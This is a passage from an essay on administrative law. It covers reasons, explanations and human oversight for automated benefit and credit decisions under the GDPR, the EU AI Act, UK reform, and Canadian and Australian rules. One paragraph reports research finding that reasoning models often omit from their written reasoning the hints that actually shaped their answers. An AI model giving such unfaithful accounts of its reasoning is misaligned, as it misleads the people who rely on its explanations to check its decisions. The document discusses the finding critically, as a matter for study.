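Suppose DWP's system gives Ruth's claim a 0.71 probability of overpayment. Her pay rose by 26% in two of the four weeks, she works for a school, and past claims with these features often involved an overpayment. These facts explain the score but don't justify a debt, because no rule makes a carer repay her allowance for having irregular pay or working at a school.

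| | Explanation of the score | Justification of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the system select this claim? | Why was Ruth not entitled to the allowance in these two weeks? |
| Kind of answer | Her pay rose by 26%, and similar claims often involved overpayments. | Her earnings, after the deductions the law allows, exceeded £196. |
| Evidence that could refute it | A test showing that the system responds to something else | A payslip, a receipt or a regulation |

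An agency can explain how a system works and still be unable to justify the decision. One sentence could have explained how Robodebt calculated people's fortnightly income, but the debts would still have been unlawful. An official with Ruth's payslips and receipts could also justify a decision even if nobody understood why the system had picked her claim.

Some scholars of administrative law conclude that authorities should meet the same standard of reasons as before, and need not explain the model's inner workings to do so. Officials are not expected to describe their brain processes, so a sound legal justification should be enough whether a person or a machine prepared the decision. This argument is persuasive for a single decision that rests on evidence in the file. But if the system mainly selects carers from one ethnic group for checks, every resulting debt may be correct while carers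 from other groups with the same debts escape notice.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) offers a way to find such problems. The paper points out that the fault often lies outside the model, for example in the purpose an agency uses it for or in its designers' assumptions. Drawing on English administrative law, it proposes that agencies keep records at every stage, from commissioning the system and choosing its training data to making individual decisions and following up their effects. A record of changes to the process would have revealed that HMRC staff had dropped the payroll check, whereas an explanation of the travel-data matches, however detailed, would not.

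Irrelevant detail can hide what matters, so more disclosure isn't always better. Cobbe and colleagues also object to making people responsible for understanding the models that affect them. A court or an auditor may need test results and design records, while Ruth needs the figures and the rule that determined her entitlement.

### Two notices

This invented notice to Ruth is inadequate:

> Our records show that your earnings were too high and that we have overpaid you Carer's Allowance. You owe £166.60. We have added a penalty of £50 because you did not report a change. If you disagree, you can ask us to look at this decision again.

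Ruth can disagree with the decision, but she can't tell what to dispute because the notice doesn't identify the weeks, the earnings or the limit. It also doesn't indicate that care costs matter, and she may well assume that DWP has already taken them into account.

An official who tried to add the missing details would have to say how DWP had treated Ruth's care costs and her changing pay, and would then learn about the neighbour and the effect of averaging. Either of these brings her earnings under the limit, so she doesn't owe the debt and nobody could write an honest, adequate notice of it.

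Now change the facts so that there is a debt. Ruth's hours go up permanently on 3 November 2025, she takes home £215 every week from then on, and she pays the neighbour £10 a week. DWP stops the allowance after two weeks. An adequate notice might read:

> You were not entitled to Carer's Allowance for the weeks beginning 3 and 10 November 2025. In those weeks a carer could earn up to £196 after tax, National Insurance and certain expenses. Your payslips show that you took home £215 each week. You told us that you pay a neighbour £10 a week to look after your mother while you work, so we deducted this, leaving £205. We considered averaging your earnings, but your pay has been the same every week since your hours went up. We paid you £83.30 for each week, so the overpayment is £166.60. You have to repay it because you did not tell us about the increase, although we asked you in your award letter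 to report changes in your earnings. We have not added a £50 penalty, because you had not missed a change before and you sent your payslips as soon as we asked. A computer check of your employer's pay data led us to review your claim. An official then made this decision using your payslips and what you told us. If any of these facts or figures is wrong, or you think we have misapplied the rules, you have one month to ask us to look at the decision again. If you still disagree, you can appeal to an independent tribunal.

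Ruth can check this notice against her own papers. If she pays the neighbour £20 a week, her earnings fall to £195 and she does not owe the debt. She can also see that DWP considered the penalty separately from the debt, which matters because the official had discretion over only one of them.

The longer notice mentions the algorithm but doesn't rely on it to justify the debt. Removing the paragraph about the computer check would make DWP less open about how it found Ruth, but the reasons for the debt would be just as strong. The notice doesn't give the score, 0.71, and Ruth would gain little from knowing it.

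### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to an explanation. The Court of Justice set out what this right involves in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already complied. The full judgment, which is free on BAILII, describes these events.

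CK went back to court, where an expert advised giving her the data about her, the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the year around her assessment, so that she could check the firm's account.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the firm had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the complexity of a system does not excuse the firm from explaining it.

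The Court suggested it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. In the second version of Ruth's case, DWP could tell her that she would have kept the allowance if she had earned £9 a week less. This gives her a precise figure to check. The same method can give a useless answer about a statistical model, such as "we would not have selected you if you worked for a shop". Even if true, this doesn't help her show that she was entitled to the money.

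The Court also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and her rejection. It held that she could use her right of access to obtain the profile behind the refusal, and that the firm had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. Even a clear account of some other calculation would not explain the decision.

This right is meant to help people give their views on an automated decision and contest it. The ruling concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and the next section explains when that is the case. It applies to public authorities as well as companies. UK courts are not bound by it but may take it into account.

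### When the explanation is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected its method. Public bodies that buy software may likewise be unable to explain how it works because the supplier's method is protected. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party's intellectual property rights protected the method.

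Under the Court's ruling, a data holder that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

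This procedure protects people better than a flat refusal, but it takes time, and CK had been waiting for an explanation since before October 2019. An agency can avoid much of the problem if, before signing a contract, it requires the supplier to allow disclosure of whatever the agency will need for its notices. If the supplier won't agree, the agency should not use the system for decisions it could not then explain.

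### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III to the Act, except for critical infrastructure systems. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out.

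Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will probably have no practical effect until 2 December 2027. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. In the text on EUR-Lex, the new date for Annex III systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date didn't change. However, according to a Council of the EU working paper on the proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Chapter III apply. Those rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

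A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that anyone can already read the list. This argument seems weak because the article also requires the system to be high-risk, but the working paper's interpretation is not binding.

People may have to wait even longer for explanations of older systems. If a system was already in use before December 2027, the Act will cover it from that date only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities that use older high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

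Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For solely automated decisions, people will therefore usually rely on the GDPR. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. But it could matter a good deal in benefits offices, where a human official often makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

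BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* should also guide Article 86, since Article 86 and the provision at issue in that case both require meaningful information. It wants organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to provide an explanation. Explaining decisions without a request would help people who don't know that an AI system was involved, but Article 86 currently gives them only a right to obtain an explanation.

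### From missing reasons to restraint

These duties support an argument for restraint. It has three premises:

1. A decision against a person needs reasons that the person can contest.
2. A bare score is not such a reason.
3. The reasons that the authority gives must be the real ones.

If the only thing in the file against Ruth is a score, the official has no contestable reason to put in the notice and may not make one up. The official therefore has to hold back, or defer the decision until the evidence arrives.

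English law functions without a general duty to give reasons, so the need for contestable reasons is partly a moral claim. That moral claim is especially hard to reject when an agency demands money from someone, because she can't defend herself without knowing what she is accused of doing.

It also assumes that doing nothing leaves the person no worse off. That is true of Ruth, who keeps her allowance, but not of an applicant with no income. Having no reason to refuse an application isn't by itself a reason to grant it. The official should then ask for the missing facts quickly, escalate the case, or make a provisional payment if the law allows one.

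### Whether a score can be a reason

Writing about US administrative law, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that an agency using machine learning can give adequate reasons without tracing how the model handled each case. They say the agency can instead explain what the model is designed to do and show through testing that it does this well.

This is convincing when the legal question is about risk. If a food safety agency inspects a restaurant because similar kitchens fail inspections twice as often as others, the prediction is a good reason for the visit. The owner can contest it by showing that the agency's data are wrong or that the model performs badly. An inspection is also a relatively small burden on the owner and gives the agency direct evidence about the kitchen.

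Ruth's entitlement, however, depends on what she earned and spent in two particular weeks. If DWP's notice cited only a 71% probability of overpayment, a carer who owed nothing couldn't refute the notice with her receipts, because they wouldn't show that the probability was wrong.

Ordinary evidence isn't certain either. Payslips can contain mistakes, and officials rely on them because they are usually right, which is also a statistical judgement. But Ruth can compare a payslip with her rota and her bank statement. A score is more useful if the system also shows which records led to it, such as two payments of £215 on particular dates. The official can then cite those payments and no longer needs the score.

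The premise therefore holds for a bare score about a past fact, but not for every use of statistics. Good test results can justify an agency's choice to use a model for selecting cases, but they don't show that a selected person owes money.

### Reasons composed afterwards

One objection to the premise that reasons must be real is that people often don't know their own. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the right far more often than the pair on the left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Officials may similarly reach a conclusion by instinct and find the arguments later. It would be unfair to demand more honesty from officials when a machine assists their decisions than when it doesn't.

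Courts deal with this by testing reasons against the record rather than investigating the official's thinking. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. English courts are also reluctant to let an authority replace its original reasons after a challenge. German law is more lenient and allows an authority to supply missing reasons while a case is before the courts.

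The German approach makes sense if the authority had good grounds but failed to write them down, and is harder to defend if the authority decided first and looked for evidence after the person sued. In Amato's case, the department obtained the records that disproved the debt only after she went to court.

The premise holds in a narrower form. An official need not prove what first made them suspicious, but must have sufficient grounds in the file before deciding. One test is to imagine the file without the score. If the payslips and Ruth's answers still support the decision, it doesn't matter that a flag prompted the official to look. If nothing else in the file supports it, the official was relying on the score, and a notice that refers only to "our records" conceals this.

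### Reasons drafted by a machine

Until recently, the effort of writing reasons provided some protection, because an official who couldn't complete the notice had a warning that something was missing. A language model can complete the notice in seconds. It can write that Ruth was overpaid because her earnings exceeded £196 in two weeks, or that she wasn't because they averaged £192.50, depending on which conclusion the official asks it to support. Both drafts would be fluent and contain only true figures, but one would leave out the fact that decides the case.

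A model's account of its own reasoning may not help either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Their developers have since released much more capable models, and the questions were not about benefits. But the result shows that a detailed written explanation can omit what produced an answer.

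The argument for restraint still holds when a machine can write plausible reasons, because an invented reason is not the actual reason for a decision. But the argument is harder to apply, since a well-written notice no longer shows that anyone found grounds for the decision.

An agency can restore some of the protection by having the official record the decisive facts, the rule and the conclusion before asking the model to turn them into a letter. The software can require a link from every factual statement to a document in the file. It can also draft the strongest argument for the opposite outcome, which in Ruth's case would probably mention averaging. These steps take time, so officials under pressure may skip them unless the system makes that difficult.

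### Using AI to scrutinise decisions

Caputo is more optimistic. Governments need expertise to deal with complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislatures and the public to understand. He thinks AI could ease this conflict by translating technical material into plain language and letting outsiders ask questions about large records cheaply. He sees the most promise in high-volume decisions that involve little discretion, such as those on benefit claims, where a system could write a personal explanation for each applicant who is refused.

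DWP's failure to average carers' fluctuating earnings suggests how this might work. If every notice had explained how the official treated such earnings, an auditor could have used a language model to search thousands of notices and might have spotted the pattern years earlier. This search would have been impossible with notices like Ruth's first one, which did not explain how her earnings were treated.

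Caputo proposes three changes to US law. Agencies would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use. A significant change to a system would require a new procedure if it amounted to changing the rule the system applies. Courts would also give more weight to decisions by agencies that had properly audited their systems. A rule like the second might have required HMRC to test its wider search of travel data before the Child Benefit rollout.

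He believes agencies could build the basic version with existing technology, though they would need to test it in each area of work. He presents a legal proposal without trial results, so it remains uncertain whether claimants would understand these explanations better or find more mistakes. He also accepts that people must be able to understand and contest the grounds for decisions about them.

Audits can't replace individual reasons. If an audit finds that 97% of an agency's overpayment decisions are correct, a court may reasonably trust the system more, but a carer among the other 3% still needs the figures that would let her show the mistake. The auditors also have to compare a sample of notices with the original payslips and receipts, because a notice that leaves out the neighbour's £30 can look complete on its own.

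## Decisions the law does not leave to a machine alone

A program could compare Ruth's pay with the limit, calculate the overpayment and send her a complete, well-reasoned notice before any official opened her file. EU law prohibits authorities from deciding cases this way unless an exception applies. The United Kingdom has mostly permitted it since February 2026, provided that Ruth can have a person review the decision afterwards.

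### Article 22 of the GDPR

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Article 22 of the GDPR now applies a similar rule to companies and public authorities throughout the EU. It covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

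If Ruth lived in an EU country with the same benefit, a notice that she owed €166.60 would be a decision with legal effect, because it would create a debt. Whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing would depend on what the official did. EU data protection authorities said in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a signature from someone who approves every case doesn't take the decision outside Article 22.

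It is harder to say when an effect is "similarly significant". A letter asking Ruth for payslips probably doesn't have such an effect, but a fraud marker that stays on her file for years might. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a study of court and regulatory decisions across the EU, Mike (2026) distinguishes missing out on a single transaction from being flagged or downgraded in a way that affects later opportunities. Mike argues that only the second is significant, and that several small automated steps can add up to a significant effect. Both ideas fit benefits administration well, although the Court of Justice hasn't adopted either as a general test.

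Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law authorises them. A benefits office can rarely use the first two. It has no contract with Ruth, and her consent would hardly be free if refusing it meant losing her allowance. The office needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. Dutch law, for example, permits automated decisions that an authority needs to make to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, but not if they involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). This exception allows an authority to automate a student grant calculated by fixed rules, but not a refusal based on a fraud score.

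For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22 requires safeguards that include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. The Court of Justice has held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide these rights too. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the authority also needs the person's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

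Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. According to Mike, the Court settled this in 2023 by treating the article as a prohibition in principle. The difference matters most to people who don't know that a machine decided their case. For example, Deanna Amato, the Australian student in the Robodebt case, could not have objected to her debt because she didn't know about it.

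In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Article 22 still had its original wording in October 2026, when Rijo said the Commission had "tried" to change the interpretation of the article as a prohibition. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 came from a separate proposal. The rewording would make little difference to benefits offices, which would still need a law that authorises the decision.

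### When a score is the decision

The credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender a poor score for a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had said that lenders refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated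 it.

The ruling applies to public bodies too. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court relied on it in a case about a system that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The employment service said its counsellors made the final decision on each person's support. The court sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the system's result determined what the counsellors decided.

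A high rate of agreement between officials and a system doesn't show whether the officials relied on its scores to make their decisions. Suppose a system rates 1,000 claimants as high risk and officials stop payments to 970 of them. If the officials obtained payslips and found 970 overpayments, they based their decisions on the payslips and used the scores only to choose whom to check. If they had nothing but the score, the score itself was the decision, even though officials signed the notices. An agency that follows scores in this way needs legal authority for the scoring itself. If another public body or a contractor produces the scores, that organisation must also comply with Article 22.

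A flag that only starts an investigation will usually fall outside Article 22, because the person keeps the benefit while an official investigates. That changes if the flag also stops payments. An EU authority that suspended payments before asking for evidence, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, could not defend this by saying officials would examine the evidence later, because the families would already have lost the payments.

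### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now make solely automated decisions with significant effects for most kinds of data, but it must:

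- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The old prohibition still applies, in a narrower form, to sensitive data. A decision based even partly on such data requires explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision. This could affect Carer's Allowance, because whether Ruth qualifies depends partly on her mother's disability, although a decision about Ruth's earnings needs only her pay and expenses.

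The reform changes less for DWP than for a bank or an employer. Since 1998, a statute has allowed the department's social security decisions to be made "by a computer" for which an officer is responsible, so the old rules would not have stopped DWP from automating Ruth's case either. Those rules would have required DWP to tell her in writing that the decision was automated, and given her a month to ask for a new decision. An authority without such a statute gains more, because the data protection rules no longer require a law that specifically authorises automation. It must still have a lawful basis for using the data, and the statute that gives it the power to decide may require a person to make the decision.

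Safeguards have a weakness, because most depend on the affected person taking action, and very few of the Robodebt debts ever reached a tribunal. Mike similarly defends the EU's prohibition by arguing that if people had to object before the law protected them, the burden would fall mainly on those least able to carry it. The UK approach has an advantage, however, because a prohibition can delay help. If a program can correctly award a benefit today, an applicant with no income gains nothing from waiting three weeks for an official to approve it.

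### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define the phrase further, but with Parliament's approval ministers can make regulations about what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

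The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. The chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the person involved in a decision should assess it when their assessment can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, and consider the relevant data. They should also be trained well enough to understand how the system works, its limits and what could go wrong. The organisation should record what the person did.

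These tests apply to each decision separately. If an agency checks 50 of 1,000 automated decisions, the other 950 remain solely automated. Designing the system or entering data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. Human involvement must also come before the agency applies the decision to the person affected, so an appeal doesn't change whether the original decision was solely automated, though it can be a safeguard.

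A compliance officer made the decision on Amato's debt, but the instructions left the officer almost no discretion to reach a different result. The decision would therefore probably fail these tests and count as solely automated under the UK definition.

The requirement to understand the system is less clear. If an official decides Ruth's case from her payslips and receipts, it is hard to see why they would need to know how the algorithm chose her file. In a similar example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager understands the software. Training matters more when the official can't check the output against anything else.

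The draft doesn't set a minimum time for a review. An official with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be enough to compare two figures but not to read a claimant's letter and find out about a neighbour's receipts. An agency should therefore measure its caseloads before it claims that its officials are meaningfully involved.

Agencies also have an incentive to overstate how much humans are involved in their decisions. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", which keeps them outside these rules. Many of the more than 30 employers the ICO worked with described their recruitment tools this way, but it found that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

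The draft may also leave out some simple systems. The ICO considers that a program isn't making a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A program that raises a debt whenever earnings exceed £196, or one that divides a year's income by 26, might fit that description. The ICO probably didn't intend to exclude such programs, since its examples of significant decisions include tax liabilities and penalties. But fixed rules caused some of the worst failures in benefits administration, so the final guidance should make clear that they are covered when they determine what a person owes or receives.

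The ICO (2026) closed the consultation on its draft guidance on AI and automated decisions on 29 May 2026. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow. Until then, the draft is good evidence of how the regulator reads the law, but a court could read the law differently.

### Oversight duties in the AI Act

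The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems even when an official makes the final decision. Point 5(a) of Annex III lists the benefits systems that count as high-risk, and would normally cover a system that estimates whether a claimant has been overpaid, and so whether the authority should reclaim money. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

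Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

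Article 26 sets duties for the organisation using the system, such as a benefits office. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also ensure that the data it enters are relevant, monitor how the system works, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The office must tell people that it is using the system to make or assist a decision about them.

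Together these duties give officials a practical basis for restraint, because software that can't record a departure from its recommendation would not comply with them. They do not guarantee that officials will depart from a recommendation when they should, a problem examined in a later section.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that older public-sector systems have until 2 August 2030. An office that introduces a risk model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to that office.

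The AI Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a program like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it. The GDPR has no such limit, because it refers to automated processing of any kind.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government decides how much human involvement a system needs by assessing its likely effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force since 2019 and covers systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a person. A department must complete a questionnaire about the system, the data and the decision, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

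| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Irreversible and permanent | A person |

The levels follow the same reasoning as the example of the tenant whose eviction could not be undone. Human review takes time, so Canada requires it where the effects of a mistake would last. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid the questionnaire by calling its system "decision support".

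However, the department assigns one level to the whole system, even though the harm depends on the person. Recovering £166.60 looks reversible and short-term, which suggests level II, but it could do lasting harm to a carer who is already behind with her rent. A department could let the system decide most cases and refer a case to an official when the person has no other income. The department also answers the questionnaire itself. The directive is a government policy rather than a statute, so it may be harder for a person to enforce than a right under the GDPR.

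### Australia's express authority rule

In Australia, a computer system may make an administrative decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, states this in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The legislation must also name a responsible person by position or title, usually a minister or the head of an agency, and it typically treats the system's decisions as that person's own.

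Without a clear rule, people may be unable to rely on what looks like a decision in their favour, as happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office sent Mr Pintarich a computer-generated letter that accepted a lump sum, including interest, in settlement of his tax debt. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that no decision to waive the interest had been made, because no official had considered the question.

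Express legal authority to automate decisions makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't make the decisions correct. Australian social security legislation already allowed computer programs to make decisions when Robodebt began. Those decisions still had to be based on evidence, which averaged income did not provide.

OPC recommends that agencies get legal advice before automating decisions that require judgement, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees also examine bills for automation of this kind, but only one bill at a time, and no general statute sets common safeguards for existing systems.

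The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions in July 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024. The framework still didn't exist on 7 September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create it. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let officials override high-risk ones, and provide a right to fast review. Private members' bills rarely become law in Australia without the government's support.

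Chaney's main example is an algorithm that decided funding for older people's care. For most of a year, officials had no power to override a wrong result. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of results that were "clearly incorrect". This account comes from a politician arguing for her own bill. If it is accurate, a person could see that a decision was probably wrong and still be unable to change it. The UK's test of meaningful involvement is supposed to identify such situations.

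### Reviews in England and Wales and in New Zealand

Data protection law regulates how an authority uses personal data, but it doesn't determine whether a machine may exercise a power that a statute gives to "the Secretary of State". The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, says in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) that such questions remain unanswered. Public law developed to hold human officials accountable, and the Commission thinks judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions.

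The Law Commission's project on automated decisions in the public sector was under way in April 2026, according to its *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026). The project will begin by identifying the most important systems across government and the legal barriers they face. It could lead to a general legal framework, reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice.

New Zealand has no overarching law on automated decision-making by government either. In April 2026 its justice minister asked the Law Commission for a review, which the Commission expected to begin around the middle of the year. In *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the Commission says that unclear rules may lead some agencies to adopt systems that expose people to poor decisions and the government to legal claims, and may lead others to avoid useful systems because they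 can't tell whether they are lawful.

### Letting a machine grant but not refuse

Some agencies let a program approve applications but require a person to make every refusal. Canada's immigration department has used a model that can approve the eligibility part of straightforward visitor visa applications. Officers make any refusals and carry out the security checks. Successful applicants get an answer sooner, and nobody loses a benefit or a visa without a person considering the case. Another reason to require a person for refusals is that a wrongful refusal often does more harm than a wrongful payment.

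The law only partly supports treating approvals differently from refusals. The UK's rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, apply only to decisions with adverse effects. The UK's general rules, in Article 22A, have no such limit, and the ICO's draft guidance lists approving a benefit as a legal effect alongside refusing one. An agency that automates its approvals must therefore still provide the safeguards. In the EU, Article 22 also refers to legal effects without requiring them to be harmful.

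A mistaken approval can harm the claimant later if the agency is allowed to take the money back. Suppose a program wrongly awards someone £83.30 a week and nobody notices for six months. The person has then been overpaid £2,165.80 and has probably spent it. Whether they have to repay it depends on the rules for that benefit. DWP can generally recover Carer's Allowance only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something, but it can recover Universal Credit even when the overpayment was entirely its own mistake.

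This changes the earlier calculation, in which the agency should pay unless the probability of ineligibility was above 0.83. If the resulting debt does the claimant another 6 units of harm, the total harm from a wrongful payment rises from 2 to 8, and the threshold falls to 10/18, or about 0.56. An agency that wants to pay quickly can keep the threshold high by promising not to recover money it paid through its own error.

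A decision that favours one person can harm another. A building permit may take away a neighbour's light, and a licence for an unsuitable childminder puts children at risk. If a landlord has one flat and 50 applicants, offering it to one means refusing the other 49. In these cases, a person should examine the approval as carefully as a refusal, and those who stand to lose may have a right to be heard.

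It is also not always clear whether a decision is an approval. Australia's aged-care algorithm determined how much funding older people received, so someone could be approved for care and still get far less than they needed. An agency that treated every award as an approval would let a program make decisions that are in effect partial refusals.

Even when the categories are clear, officials may not consider the remaining cases afresh. Suppose a program approves 700 of 1,000 applications and sends the other 300 to officials, who refuse 285. Those 285 people may not have qualified, but the officials also know that the program did not approve these cases, and they may treat that as a reason to refuse. If they draw strongly on it, the program has made the refusals too under the reasoning in SCHUFA. All 300 applicants, including any who were entitled to the money, have also waited longer than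 the other 700.

Some automated refusals do little harm. If the pension age is 66 and an applicant is 40, an immediate refusal that states both figures is more useful than the same answer from an official a month later. If the agency recorded the wrong date of birth, the applicant can see the mistake and correct it.

It is therefore better to decide what to automate by what happens after a mistake than by whether the answer is yes or no. A program can safely approve an application if the agency alone will bear any loss from a mistake. It can safely refuse one if the reason is a simple fact that the applicant can check, and a person will quickly correct the decision if that fact is wrong.

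## Discretion and the power to depart from the recommendation

Whether someone has reached pension age is a matter of fact, so the official has no choice to make, but the £50 penalty in Ruth's case is discretionary. Suppose DWP's system recommends the penalty whenever a carer reports a change late, and Ruth was late because her mother was in hospital. Even if every fact the system used was correct, the official might still have good reason to waive it.

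### What a power to choose requires

Parliament let DWP decide whether to charge a carer £50 for a late report, although it could have made the charge automatic. Somebody therefore has to consider whether a penalty is right for each carer. An official who charges everyone without doing so is in effect applying a harsher law than the one Parliament passed.

Judges in common-law countries enforce this duty through two rules. The first forbids an authority to fetter its discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that it never considers exceptions. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The government could give firms grants towards new equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, challenged the refusal and lost in the House of Lords. Lord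 Reid accepted that an authority with a great many applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

The second rule forbids an authority from letting another body make its decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was never to allow this if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could give a colleague's opinion great weight but had to reach his own conclusion.

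Australia has both rules in statute. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a court can set aside a federal decision if the official exercised a discretion at another person's behest, or followed a policy "without regard to the merits of the particular case".

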